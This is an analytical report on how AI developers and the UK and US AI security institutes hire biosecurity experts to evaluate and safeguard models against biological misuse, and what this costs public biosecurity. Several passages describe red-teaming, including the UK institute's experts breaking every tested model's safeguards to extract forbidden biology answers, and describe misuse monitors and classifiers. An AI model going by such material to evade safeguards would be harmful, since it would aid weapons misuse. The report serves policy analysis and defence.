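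Anthropic says it deliberately drew the first boundary too widely, because a more precise one would have taken weeks or months of further work and it did not want to keep the model from everyone else in the meantime. If so, the over-blocking shows that the company released the model before its biologists had finished, not that they misunderstood biology. The size of the later improvement suggests much of the original blocking was unnecessary and could be removed with a fairly short period of expert work. But the 85 per cent figure is the company's own, and it measures only how often the classifier fires. Anthropic said the new version still generally caught harmful and dual-use research requests, but did not say how often it missed them.

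The update did little for professional biologists. Fable 5 continued to hand off questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that the model was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The people who still could not use it for their work presumably included many in vaccines and outbreak response, some of them former colleagues of the specialists AI developers had hired.

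In response, Anthropic chose to vet users as well as their questions. By September it had set up a biology access programme with the US government, which it announced in *Made with Fable 5.1*. Researchers can apply through its Life Sciences Verification Program for models with more permissive biological safeguards, including the newer model described in *Claude Mythos 5.2*. To get access to that model, their organisation must still pass Anthropic's vetting.

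## OpenAI and Google DeepMind: investigators, advisers and biodefence programmes

Anthropic has not named the biologists who test its models, but Samantha Arnett, OpenAI's CBRN investigator, has a public biography. She has one because she sits on the committee on AI-enabled biological threats at the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. Most of her listed career was in national security.

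### From national security to account investigations

According to the National Academies, Arnett's earlier employers include the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, and the National Security Council staff. She has led teams that assessed weapons threats, managed threat-reduction programmes and advised senior leaders. She has a doctorate in bio-organic chemistry and postdoctoral training in immunology and microbial sciences, so she can presumably follow the science in a suspicious conversation herself.

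OpenAI advertised for a similar investigator in March 2026. The work begins roughly where automated monitoring stops. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes monitors that look for risky biological activity and block responses that seem unsafe. A blocked response triggers an automated review and, if necessary, a human one. OpenAI can then suspend the account, investigate the user and, in egregious cases, notify law enforcement. According to OpenAI's *Abuse Investigator (CBRN)* (2026), the investigator handles urgent cases, searches the open internet to understand the abuse, and helps decide what to do about the user. The investigator also designs signals that would reveal similar users earlier, so OpenAI wanted someone familiar with Python and with SQL, a language for searching databases.

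OpenAI thinks a would-be attacker would have to consult a model repeatedly over weeks or months, Nikki Teran reports in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, an assessment for NTI. That is part of the reason the company needs people to investigate accounts. Suppose a user asks about growing a bacterium in March and about farm-spraying equipment in May. A bench scientist can judge whether the questions fit together technically, but someone who has assessed weapons programmes has more practice at guessing from limited evidence whether the user is a student, a farmer or someone planning an attack, and also knows which government office to alert.

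OpenAI required applicants to be able to hold a US security clearance, and therefore to be American citizens. They did not need to have a clearance already, and OpenAI would accept relevant education in place of five years' experience of tracking misuse. The rule still limited OpenAI to people whom a federal biodefence office could also hire, so it could not ease the competition for them by recruiting foreign virologists.

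Without dates for Arnett's earlier posts, we can't tell whether her move deprived the government of expertise. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* reports that the current administration broke up parts of the intelligence director's office responsible for biological threats. Arnett may have left a working team short of an expert, left a team that was about to close, or done neither.

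Arnett's committee seat is some evidence that expertise can flow back to public bodies. She is the only one of the committee's 15 members who works for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and she had already worked on vaccine prioritisation as a fellow at the National Academies. An investigator sees what people ask when they try to misuse a model, which almost nobody else in biosecurity sees. If the committee could publish even the general patterns, a health ministry or DNA-synthesis firm might learn where to look for threats. But the details belong to her employer, and many are probably too sensitive to print. The committee may also have to consider recommendations that would affect OpenAI. Her seat is a real contribution, but a much smaller one than a return to public service, partly because it takes far less of her time than a government job would.

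### Which OpenAI jobs call for a biosecurity career

OpenAI's most senior advertised post on biological risk, *Research Lead, Chemical & Biological Risk*, did not require a biologist. The post was open when Konrad wrote about it in January 2026. Its holder would be in charge of all measures against chemical and biological misuse across every product, and would choose the technical strategy, decide the trade-offs and have the defences tested against new kinds of attack. OpenAI wanted experience in deep learning, training large language models and building safeguards at scale, and listed knowledge of biosecurity or computational biology only as "nice to have".

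The preparedness team also looked mainly for engineers. OpenAI did not ask for a background in biology for the job of *Researcher, Frontier Biological and Chemical Risks*. The new hire would build tests from realistic threat models, choose the data and marking rules, advise on thresholds, and check that old tests still worked. Company leaders would rely on the results when making launch decisions.

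OpenAI's *Model Policy Manager* role is for someone who can turn biosecurity knowledge into rules for how a model should answer. Much of the work is sorting topics in chemistry and biology by how dangerous they are. OpenAI uses these categories in its training data, tests and monitoring, so one specialist's decision about how to classify pathogen research could affect a very large number of conversations.

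| OpenAI post | Main task | Biological or CBRN background sought |
|---|---|---|
| Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist | Direct expert testing and the bio bounty | At least eight years' technical experience |
| Abuse Investigator (CBRN) | Find and stop users who seek weapons | Leading experience in biosecurity or a related field |
| Model Policy Manager | Write rules for the model's answers | Strong expertise in biology, chemistry or a related field |
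| Researcher, Frontier Biological and Chemical Risks | Build and maintain capability tests | None listed |
| Research Lead, Chemical & Biological Risk | Build and run the safeguards | Helpful but optional |

Anthropic often looked for one person with both biosecurity and engineering skills, while OpenAI seems more willing to split the work between biosecurity specialists and engineers. A count of OpenAI vacancies with "biological" in the title would therefore overstate the company's demand for biosecurity staff. But the people it does want from the biosecurity field tend to be experienced, and they are the hardest for the field to replace.

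OpenAI also uses specialists from outside the company. By its own account, it first consulted academic researchers and experts on biosecurity, bioweapons and bioterrorism to decide which threats to plan for and how to measure them. Trainers with master's degrees and doctorates in biology then helped to write and check the test data. Later, expert red-teamers tried to get past the finished safeguards. OpenAI found that few people were both practised at breaking into models and able to tell whether the answers they extracted were dangerous, so it teamed red-teamers with biologists for the most sophisticated tests.

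Advisory work probably does less damage to biosecurity than recruitment, since an adviser can keep a post elsewhere. It could help if a biologist returns to a public-health laboratory knowing how people attack AI systems. OpenAI has not published a list of these advisers or the hours they worked, so the size of the effect is unknown.

### The ChatGPT agent safeguards and who judged them

The biggest early test of this expertise was ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse websites, run code and carry out multi-step research. OpenAI labelled it "High" as a precaution, a category for models that could meaningfully help a novice with basic relevant training create a biological or chemical threat. The company had no definitive evidence that the agent could do so.

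Teran, a senior technical consultant to NTI's biological programme, describes the resulting rules as a traffic-light system. The system blocks red requests, such as direct requests for help with a weapon, which have no legitimate purpose. Yellow requests could be dangerous but might come from a real scientist, so they usually get a general answer. Green requests are for basic science, and the system mostly allows them. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitored conversations about biology, had people and software watch for violations, and prepared to fix weaknesses quickly.

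Teran called the approach "industry-leading" and praised OpenAI for acting before it had proof of danger, publishing a detailed account of its tests and bringing in outside red-teamers. She also left large questions open: whether the traffic lights would withstand jailbreaking, how OpenAI would vet researchers who needed fuller answers, and how quickly it would notice a determined attacker.

An obvious objection is that OpenAI was judging its own product. Its Safety Advisory Group, which assesses the remaining risk before a high-risk launch, is made up of internal leaders. The group advises management, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI works with government institutes and other outside testers, but they do not have the final say. Teran's assessment does not really answer the objection, because she relies on OpenAI's description of its safeguards and reports no tests of her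 own.

The objection has less force against the "High" label than against OpenAI's next judgement, that its protections were good enough to release the agent. The label obliged the company to add protections that could delay or restrict a product, so it had little commercial reason to apply the label without cause. Releasing the agent, however, was in its commercial interest.

OpenAI admits that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a biological weapon. One is that an attacker would need weeks or months of conversation with a model. That was plausible in 2025, but a more capable model might give the same help in fewer exchanges, and a system that looks for prolonged misuse would then have less to detect. Checking this assumption would require biosecurity experts who have access to the safeguards and no stake in the launch.

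### OpenAI as a biodefence supplier

OpenAI has also begun to act as a biodefence organisation. In July 2025 it hosted a summit of more than 50 government experts at its San Francisco headquarters. According to a Washington Post report published in the Philadelphia Inquirer, the summit was about using OpenAI's systems for biological defence. The report discloses that the Post has a content partnership with OpenAI. Teran gives a similar account and mentions "some exploration" of how to reduce dual-use risks. The experts presumably learned a good deal about the models, but they were also potential customers for OpenAI, and the White House was losing its own biosecurity staff at the time.

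Before the summit, OpenAI had said that advances in AI and biosecurity would create opportunities for new start-ups and that safety and security services would become more attractive to investors. It said it would be "actively involved" in speeding this up. If such firms grow, they could employ biosecurity specialists who do not want to work for an AI developer. However, an investor that also sells AI models has a reason to prefer firms that build on its models.

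Rosalind Biodefense, which OpenAI launched in May 2026, is a more concrete case. It uses GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-sciences research that the company offers only to approved users. There are two ways in. Developers of defensive tools can apply for sponsored access and help with launching their products, while selected US government bodies and allied partners can request access for public-health and biodefence work. In OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, the company names several early partners:

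- Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which screens DNA orders by what a sequence does, planned to test the model in software that writes threat assessments.
- Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory was examining whether it could help scientists choose better candidates for drugs and vaccines.
- The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory intended to add it to a system for screening altered enzymes.
- CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, received access for its effort to produce vaccines against new epidemics faster.

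All of these organisations already did biodefence or epidemic work, so the programme gives existing specialists a new tool without anyone changing jobs. Fourth Eon's screening could also be useful to DNA-synthesis firms that never deal with OpenAI. But OpenAI is offering model access and launch support, not money for staff, so a laboratory short of biologists will remain short of them, though each may get through more work.

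OpenAI writes in its June 2026 action plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, that AI for early warning should strengthen existing surveillance and response institutions, "not displace them". It acknowledges that biodefence also depends on laboratories, manufacturing and public-health expertise, and asks governments to fund facilities for checking the models' results. It promises to measure success by outcomes such as faster scientific response and earlier warning, but sets no numerical targets. It also does not explain whether partners could move their tools to another company's model.

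OpenAI chooses its partners for GPT-Rosalind, sets the permitted uses, and can narrow or withdraw access. Such control is reasonable for a model that could help an attacker, but a public laboratory that reorganises its work around GPT-Rosalind would depend on a private company's decisions. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access*, notes that President Trump had just postponed an order to create a government review of powerful models before release, and argues that OpenAI was therefore setting its own terms for early government access in biology. The company also had a $200 million pilot with the Defense Department and deployments at three national laboratories, including Livermore.

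The dependence seems possible but not yet established, since most of the partners had only begun to try the model. Fourth Eon also gets support for its screening tools from the philanthropic fund Sentinel Bio, according to GCBR Organization Updates (2026), a newsletter in which biosecurity groups report their news. Sentinel Bio also incubated BioTrust, a start-up that builds systems AI companies can use to check who their users are. In July 2026 BioTrust was looking for engineers and someone to lead its work on credentials. These new jobs are outside the AI developers but exist because the developers need the service.

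OpenAI could create more work outside the company by supporting regulation than through its own programme. According to the same newsletter, its chief executive, Sam Altman, joined Anthropic's Dario Amodei and biosecurity specialists in an open letter calling for mandatory screening of DNA orders. If Congress passed such a requirement, every synthesis firm that does not already screen would need staff or contractors to do it. It would also increase demand for the specialists OpenAI is trying to hire.

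### Google DeepMind's quieter recruitment

Google DeepMind had biological risks to consider before chatbots became good at virology, because it builds specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The company's *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* (2024) describes earlier discussions of AI and biosecurity as rare and often limited to a handful of people. The company consulted a much broader group of experts for AlphaFold 3.

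A European Leadership Network biography of Jonas Sandbrink, the former biosecurity fellow who went to the UK AI Security Institute, lists "Biosecurity Advisor for Google DeepMind" among his past roles. It gives no dates or duties, so it doesn't show whether he was an employee or an occasional consultant, or what the company learned from him.

Konrad found that Google DeepMind had advertised for a biosecurity research scientist by about the start of 2025. In *Research Scientist, Biosecurity, Science*, the company sought a biologist with a doctorate and experience of protein structures to work out how people might misuse its specialised models. It also expected the scientist to attend conferences and join public policy discussions, one of the few explicit provisions for sharing expertise in these job listings.

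By July 2026 the company was also hiring people to work on the risks of general-purpose models. It wanted a lead threat modeller in London for CBRN and explosives. According to a machine-written summary on Effective Altruism's job board, the person would design risk evaluations, improve safeguards and deal with governments and outside experts. The biosecurity newsletter listed the vacancy alongside jobs at Sentinel Bio and other nonprofits. If a reader took the DeepMind job instead of one of those, the nonprofit would lose a possible recruit, but the loss would not appear in a list of departures.

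Google DeepMind also advertised for two virologists that month. The *Senior Virologist* would have extensive laboratory experience, preferably at biosafety level 2 or above, and would preferably know the Biological Weapons Convention. Level 2 laboratories are common in universities and hospitals, so the company could recruit from far more people than the few who have worked with the most dangerous pathogens. The advertisement for the more senior post, *Principal Virologist, Responsible Development and Innovation, DeepMind* (2026), appeared at the end of July and, according to Effective Altruism, closed on 28 August. The successful candidate would test models against biological threats and help to shape the safeguards.

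Google DeepMind does not appear to have published how many biosecurity staff it has, where they worked before or whether it filled these posts. It has no publicly documented case as informative as Arnett's at OpenAI.

Google DeepMind has been more open about its work with other organisations. Its *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026), published in July, sets out a joint programme with Isomorphic Labs, its sister company in drug discovery, to prevent misuse of its models and help others prepare for outbreaks. Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) reports more than 15 partnerships over the previous year, including some with governments and biosecurity organisations. The programme covers tracking pathogens, designing vaccines and treatments, and responding to outbreaks, so it overlaps heavily with OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense. A health agency that dislikes OpenAI's terms can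 therefore approach Google DeepMind instead, and may have a third option in Anthropic's access programme.

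## The UK AI Security Institute's chemical and biological team

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) works with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind but has no commercial model of its own. It is part of the UK government, which also runs Britain's biodefence laboratory and public-health agency, so specialists who join from either body stay in the public sector.

### Who is on the team

The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* records 23 new researchers between October 2023 and February 2024, and a technical team of more than 30 by May 2024. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported a staff of roughly 100 from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, including weapons inspectors and public-health researchers. That figure covers the whole institute, which also studies cyberattacks, persuasion and loss of control. The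 size of the chemical and biological team does not appear to be public.

The team includes virologists, bacteriologists, machine-learning researchers, software engineers, behavioural scientists, biosecurity experts and long-standing specialists in chemical and biological policy. In its 2026 advertisement for a virologist, the AI Security Institute asked for someone who could tell whether a model's answer is scientifically meaningful or merely sounds plausible. The virologist would also design marking schemes and look for false positives and false negatives. Coding was only a bonus, because the team has engineers and the institute can hire a virologist who has spent a whole career on viruses. Anthropic, by contrast, wanted its red-team biologist to write clean Python.

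The institute said the team would "hugely scale" its testing and research over the following year and work more closely with drug companies and the security services. Some of the new roles will be in engineering rather than biology. The institute's *Senior Software Engineer, Chem-Bio* describes a new engineering group within the team that will build shared software for its researchers.

### Who can get through the vetting

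Most British government work on weapons requires security clearance. The team's listings mention two levels, Security Check (SC) and the more demanding Developed Vetting (DV). The third row below comes from the AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, an open call for people who want to join the team but see no suitable vacancy.

| Listing | Nationality | Clearance | UK residence expected |
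|---|---|---|---|
| Virologist | No fixed rule | SC, then DV | Normally 5 years for SC, around 10 for DV |
| Senior software engineer | UK nationals only, including dual nationals | SC, possibly DV | Normally 5 years for SC, around 10 for DV |
| Open call, all chemical and biological posts | No fixed rule | DV | 5 of the last 10 years, with 12 months unbroken |

The strictest nationality rule applies to a job that requires no biology. For the virologist job, the institute asks applicants whether they are citizens of the UK, the US, Canada, Australia or New Zealand, but says it may be able to hire people of any nationality.

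The residence requirements probably exclude more virologists than the nationality requirements do. A German virologist who joined a London laboratory in 2019 would meet the residence requirement in the open call but not the ten years of residence specified in the virologist advertisement. A colleague who arrived in 2023 would probably meet neither. The institute does not explain why the requirements differ, and words such as "typically" leave room for exceptions.

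These vetting rules make it difficult to hire specialists from abroad, such as virologists, who would add to the British workforce. People who already have clearance are the easiest to clear, and the institute lists existing clearance as an advantage. It also lists experience at the Ministry of Defence, the health department, the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), or Dstl, the defence laboratory whose main site is at Porton Down. None of this is compulsory, and the same list includes universities, biotech firms and AI developers. But together, the vetting and the listed advantages favour people who already do biosecurity work for the government.

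The virologist must also work at least nine days a fortnight. A hospital virologist who took the job could keep one day every two weeks at her old laboratory, which is not enough time to run a laboratory. The institute takes some people on secondment, but it has not said how many of them are biologists.

### Three documented careers

Jonas Sandbrink first researched vaccine technologies and the epidemiology of infectious diseases. According to his European Leadership Network biography, he then worked on catastrophic biological risks at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and later served as a biological security adviser at the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the British government. He also advised Google DeepMind, but that role is undated and may have come before, during or after his Cabinet Office post.

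Sandbrink's later move to the AI Security Institute is unconfirmed. The biography does not mention it, and no institutional page appears to give his title or start date there. Even without it, he had worked on biosecurity for a university, a government and an AI developer while still a doctoral student. It is hard to say which of these employers lost him. The Cabinet Office may have had to replace him, but he had not left the field, since the biography describes his research at the time as covering both synthetic biology and AI.

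Jake Pencharz was already working at the institute when the Johns Hopkins biosecurity fellowship admitted him to its class of 2025, so he moved in the opposite direction, at least for part of his time. The class list gives his employer but not his earlier career, so he may have been a biologist who had moved into AI or an engineer who was learning about biosecurity. If he was an engineer, the institute would have brought someone new into biosecurity.

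The third person stayed in academia. A University of Birmingham research record shows that one of its academics joined the government's Biosecurity Leadership Council in September 2023, and lists a related project called "AISI LLM testing" (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind a chatbot). The council, now called the Responsible Innovation Advisory Panel, meets quarterly and includes experts from industry, universities and think tanks. It recommended the voluntary guidance on screening DNA orders that the government later published. If the project belongs to the same academic, that person has helped with both DNA policy and AI testing.

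### What the team has found

Most of the published results are in the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which came out in December 2025 and draws on two years of tests of more than 30 AI systems. The report includes several kinds of biological and chemical tests.

The simplest uses two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one in biology and one in chemistry. People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38 per cent on the biology set and 48 per cent on the chemistry set. A model first beat the biology experts in early 2024, and by 2025 the best model scored about 60 per cent higher than they had, which implies a score of roughly 61 per cent. However, the institute counted four or more years in biosecurity policy as equivalent experience. A policy specialist may know very little about laboratory technique, so the baseline may be somewhat lower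 than one set entirely by working biologists.

In a harder test, models write a protocol, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. AI graders score each protocol out of ten, and a score below five means it lacks something essential. The institute had some protocols carried out in a laboratory to check the scores. Models began to write feasible protocols in late 2024.

The institute also compared non-experts who used a model to write a protocol for recovering a virus with others who had only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high with the model (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20 in 100 people succeeded with the internet alone, for example, this would mean that about 54 in 100 succeeded with the model, or 2.7 times as many.

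The institute also tests how well models troubleshoot failed experiments. By late 2025 every leading model it tested outperformed experts at giving written troubleshooting advice, and the best scored almost 90 per cent higher. Models did not overtake experts on questions with photographs, such as images of bacterial colonies, until mid-2025. They still struggled to design a complete plasmid, a ring of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering. They could find the right sequences online but often failed to join them in the correct order.

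These results all concern advice given on a screen. The institute says its internal studies found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more did better, but it gives no figures. The heavier users may have been more diligent, and the institute does not say how many people would have succeeded without the model. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* tested this directly with 153 novices in a laboratory. It found no significant advantage from mid-2025 models on its hardest measure, which surprised many experts. The two results do not strictly contradict each other, but the trial is a good reason not to read the 4.7 figure as a measure of what people can do in a laboratory. Today's models are considerably stronger than those in either study.

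The institute's experts have also broken the safeguards of every system they have tested. Two of these models were released six months apart. Finding a method that reliably extracted answers to forbidden biology questions took the experts ten minutes on the earlier model and more than seven hours on the later one, where they had to invent a new attack.

The team has since moved on to specialised biological models, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, had urged the institute to assess. The institute published two studies in October 2026. The first found that removing dangerous data before training a protein model works as a safeguard, but that further training may undo the protection. The second tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild published biological tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the original tools offers less protection.

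### Who receives the results

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* lists three intended uses for the institute's findings: informing officials and national-security partners, turning the findings into international standards, and helping developers fix weaknesses. The institute describes its plans on cyberattacks and crime in some detail but withholds those on biology. People with clearance can presumably see much more. The public material is probably of as little practical use to a DNA-synthesis firm as Anthropic's is.

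Developers receive findings directly. In the UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report June 2023* (2025), ministers said the government had worked with companies on AI-assisted chemical and biological misuse and helped them develop their own risk thresholds. They listed this testing capability as an achievement of the national biosecurity strategy, alongside new guidance on DNA orders and projects to strengthen the treaty against biological weapons.

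A year later, the UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026) counted the trends report as progress on the strategy, promised a second edition to inform policy, and committed the government to examining options for legislation on AI-enabled biological risks. The team's findings may well have encouraged that commitment, though the government does not say so. The Starmer government, which made the commitment, has since ended, so any bill would have to come from its successor.

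### The rest of British biosecurity

The strategy requires specialists in many other places. The 2025 implementation report describes a Cabinet Office taskforce of officials and outside experts, a team to speed up diagnostic tests, and a consortium led by Dstl to build skills across ten laboratories in microbial forensics (tracing where a pathogen came from). The consortium's laboratory network started with just over £1 million. The government said it had reviewed its biosecurity capabilities and acted on the gaps, but it did not publish a headcount, a vacancy rate or a list of scarce skills.

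In 2026 the UK Government reported that more than 570 experts from 43 departments and devolved governments had attended technical webinars on biosurveillance. This gives only a limited indication of the workforce's size, because the attendees probably include vets, plant-health staff and data analysts who could not do a virologist's job. Twenty recruits to the institute would be less than 4 per cent of a group that size, but their loss would matter much more if several came from the same small laboratory.

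King's College London's *Two years on, Britain's Biological Security Strategy makes strides* argued in 2025 that the real test was whether investment would match the strategy's ambition. The government has since increased funding for buildings, announcing more than £1.83 billion for a network of biosecurity centres, including £580 million for Porton Down and £1 billion for the animal-health laboratories at Weybridge. The new laboratories will need staff, some of whom will have the background described in the institute's advertisement for a virologist.

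Rapid genetic testing for respiratory infections has expanded more slowly than the government hoped. The government planned to extend it from 10 hospital trusts to as many as 30, and a year later had 18 active sites. The delay could have come from money, equipment or procurement as easily as from staffing, but a service like this would suffer if experienced microbiologists became harder to hire.

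Outside government, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's biosecurity unit made three senior hires in 2026, according to GCBR Organization Updates: Scott Allen as associate director, Carl Mayers as senior adviser and Michael Mahar as senior policy manager. The newsletter does not list their previous employers. If they left government laboratories, a biosecurity think tank caused the gap there, and AI had little to do with it. The centre was also looking for contractors in areas including disease surveillance, protective equipment and arms control.

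The centre's own work makes it hard to separate biosecurity from AI. Sophie Rose, then its senior biosecurity policy adviser, told the UK Parliament that the centre had separate teams for biosecurity, AI and risk management. Yet the European Commission chose the centre's biosecurity director, Cassidy Nelson, for the scientific panel that advises on the EU's AI law. She kept her post at the centre while giving some of her time to the panel.

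### Is a move within government a loss?

If a UKHSA virologist who helps identify unusual infections joins the institute, there is a strong case that her move is no loss at all. She still works for the government on biological threats, and the government counts her new team's work as part of its biosecurity strategy. Her clearance lets her discuss sensitive results with former colleagues at UKHSA or Dstl. Without people like her, ministers would have to rely on an AI developer's own account of what its model can do. One good virologist might improve the safeguards on a system that hundreds of millions of people use.

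The counterargument is that government posts are not interchangeable. In the year to July 2026, British agencies dealt with measles, a severe meningitis outbreak in Canterbury and a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship, while an Ebola-type virus spread in central Africa. An expert who tests chatbots in Whitehall cannot also sequence samples in a UKHSA laboratory, and her practical skills will fade if she stays away for years. Her move leaves the government's total number of virologists unchanged, but the laboratory may have to replace her with someone who needs years to learn the job. The institute also tops up base salaries with a technical allowance, which may make it hard for the laboratory to win her back. Once she has experience of testing AI models, she could also easily move to an AI developer.

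For policy advisers, the first argument seems right. Someone who wrote biosecurity policy in the Cabinet Office and now advises on AI and biology is doing much the same work, probably for some of the same ministers. The second argument has more force for laboratory specialists, because the government gains expertise at the institute by losing some at a laboratory. A two-year secondment would reduce that loss considerably, provided the laboratory could afford cover in the meantime. The government already has an internal framework for measuring progress on the strategy. If the framework also tracked specialist vacancies and the departments that recruits came from, officials could see whether the institute was weakening any particular laboratory.

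## The US government: new AI testing posts and a shrinking biosecurity staff

A British virologist who joins the AI Security Institute moves within a government that still funds biosecurity. In the United States, the Biden administration founded an AI testing institute, and the Trump administration then made deep cuts to the White House staff working on biological threats. An American biosecurity official who now works on AI may have left a post the government wanted to keep, or may have moved after losing their job.

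### Stephanie Guerra's route from the White House to RAND

Stephanie Guerra's career is the best documented of the American cases, and she seems to have left the White House before the cuts. She is a molecular biologist who worked on opioid safety and pandemic preparedness at the Department of Veterans Affairs. NCMBC's *Bio*, a profile from a military business centre in North Carolina, lists her next job as senior policy advisor for biosecurity at the White House science office. Aspen Security Forum's *Stephanie Guerra*, an undated profile, places her at RAND, lists the science office and Veterans Affairs as her most recent previous employers, and does not mention CAISI. She therefore probably spent a first period at RAND between the White House and CAISI.

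At CAISI she headed strategic partnerships and led efforts to evaluate the national-security risks of advanced AI. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, she held that job under both the Biden and Trump administrations. She must have started by January 2025, when CAISI was still called the AI Safety Institute, so the later cuts cannot explain why she left the White House. There is no public information on whether anyone took over her White House work, but the biosecurity team there was large at the end of the Biden term, so her departure can't have done it much harm.

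By May 2026 she was back at RAND, where she helped write up a workshop on AI-enabled biological threats (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats*, 2026). Her reason for leaving CAISI is not public either.

She was lead author of an August RAND study with nine proposals for preventing a large biological attack that uses AI. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) groups them under four aims: managing access to dangerous information, making materials harder to get, detecting misuse early, and deterring attackers. The study treats public-health preparedness as a form of deterrence, presumably because attackers have less reason to strike a target that can contain the outbreak. Guerra told Axios she was more concerned about open biological data from universities than about drug companies'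 data, which is mostly private. She wants tiered access, so that legitimate scientists can still use the datasets that are most easily misused.

A health ministry or the keeper of a biological database could use these proposals without dealing with an AI developer. Some of the ideas presumably come from her time at CAISI, although she had worked on biodefence for years before that. Of the moves described so far, hers comes closest to an expert taking an AI job and then bringing her expertise back to the wider field. However, she went to a nonprofit and no longer works for the government.

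### What CAISI does on biological risk

CAISI, which became CAISSI in September 2026, tests models from companies that take part voluntarily. CAISSI says its chemical and biological team evaluates AI systems that predict and design biological molecules, writes benchmarks (standard tests that track progress), and interprets the results for national security. According to CSIS, the institute also evaluates foreign models and, under its original name, chaired a federal taskforce on AI testing that includes the Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health.

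The U.S. Department of Commerce told CAISI, which it oversees, to develop test methods with the defence, energy and homeland-security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies. This is sensible for a small institute, which can borrow specialists it could not afford to hire. But it works only while the other agencies have specialists to lend, and the administration has broken up biological-threat offices at Homeland Security and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

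Outside experts disagree about how much CAISI should test. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* recommends concentrating on risks that could cause a pandemic. It argues that dozens of biological tests would be hard to afford, might draw attention to lesser dangers, and would largely repeat what the companies already do. CSIS wants CAISI to test the most powerful specialised biological models too, including those from universities and nonprofits. CSIS's proposal would fill a gap, since university labs that release models have no preparedness teams. But CAISI would need biologists who understand these models, and it was still advertising for one in early 2026.

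The wider biosecurity field sees little of this work. In June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. At the end of that month a Republican senator asked the White House to let publication resume (Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026)), but it still had not resumed in November, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Transformer adds that OpenAI's and Anthropic's published accounts of GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. This is weak evidence about the biologists, since CAISI may have reported problems privately and many of the weaknesses may have been unrelated to biology.

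A DNA-synthesis firm would benefit more from CAISI's parent agency, NIST. CSIS describes NIST projects to build test data for DNA-order screening, set requirements for databases of dangerous sequences and make screening practices more consistent across countries. NIST's AI consortium has about 280 members and a group on chemical and biological security, but FedScoop could find no public record of the consortium's meetings or accomplishments since 2024.

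### How many biologists CAISI has, and what it can pay them

No count of CAISI's biologists is readily available, although one may exist in budget papers or testimony to Congress. The British institute had roughly 100 staff in 2026 and, according to Transformer, more than three times as many people as CAISI. That would put CAISI at fewer than about 35 people, divided among six teams. Its chemical and biological team is therefore probably a handful of people, some of whom may be chemists or engineers. CAISI also uses outside contractors. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* mentions a contract with CAISI for biological research and development.

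In May 2026 CAISI advertised for a biologist to lead its testing of large language models, at $121,785 to $197,200 a year. The maximum is about $118,000 less than the minimum Anthropic offered a red-team biologist in 2025. Closing that gap for five biologists, if federal pay rules allowed it, would cost about $590,000 a year, nearly 6 per cent of a $10 million budget.

The job requirements made recruiting difficult, as did the pay. NIST's posting for a *Biologist, Lead for Large Language Model Chemical-Biological Security Evaluations* required a current top-secret clearance with access to classified intelligence, so a former official whose clearance had lapsed could not apply until she regained it. It also required at least a year's experience of chemical and biological security tests on AI systems. Few people outside AI developers, testing contractors and the government have run such tests,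 and not many of them would also have the clearance. By the end of September CAISI was no longer hiring, so it had either filled the post or suspended the search.

CAISI's budget has not grown with its work. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years (FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*), while the administration's AI plan gave it seventeen tasks. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, puts the money available this year at about $15 million. That figure includes half of a two-year, $10 million government loan, which is a poor basis for permanent posts.

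The House science committee has approved a bill that would give CAISI $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the institute needs about $100 million. In 2025 the administration proposed a cut of nearly 30 per cent for NIST as a whole, with the loss of nearly 500 jobs, but CAISI's funding did not fall. CAISI is under pressure because its budget is flat, its workload is growing and other employers pay far more.

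Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July that testing experts are especially hard to recruit because they can easily earn more in the private sector. He was talking about testing experts in general, and machine-learning engineers may be harder to recruit than biologists, who have fewer high-paying employers. But a biologist with a year or two at CAISI has the background AI developers look for, so the institute may find it harder to keep biologists than to recruit them.

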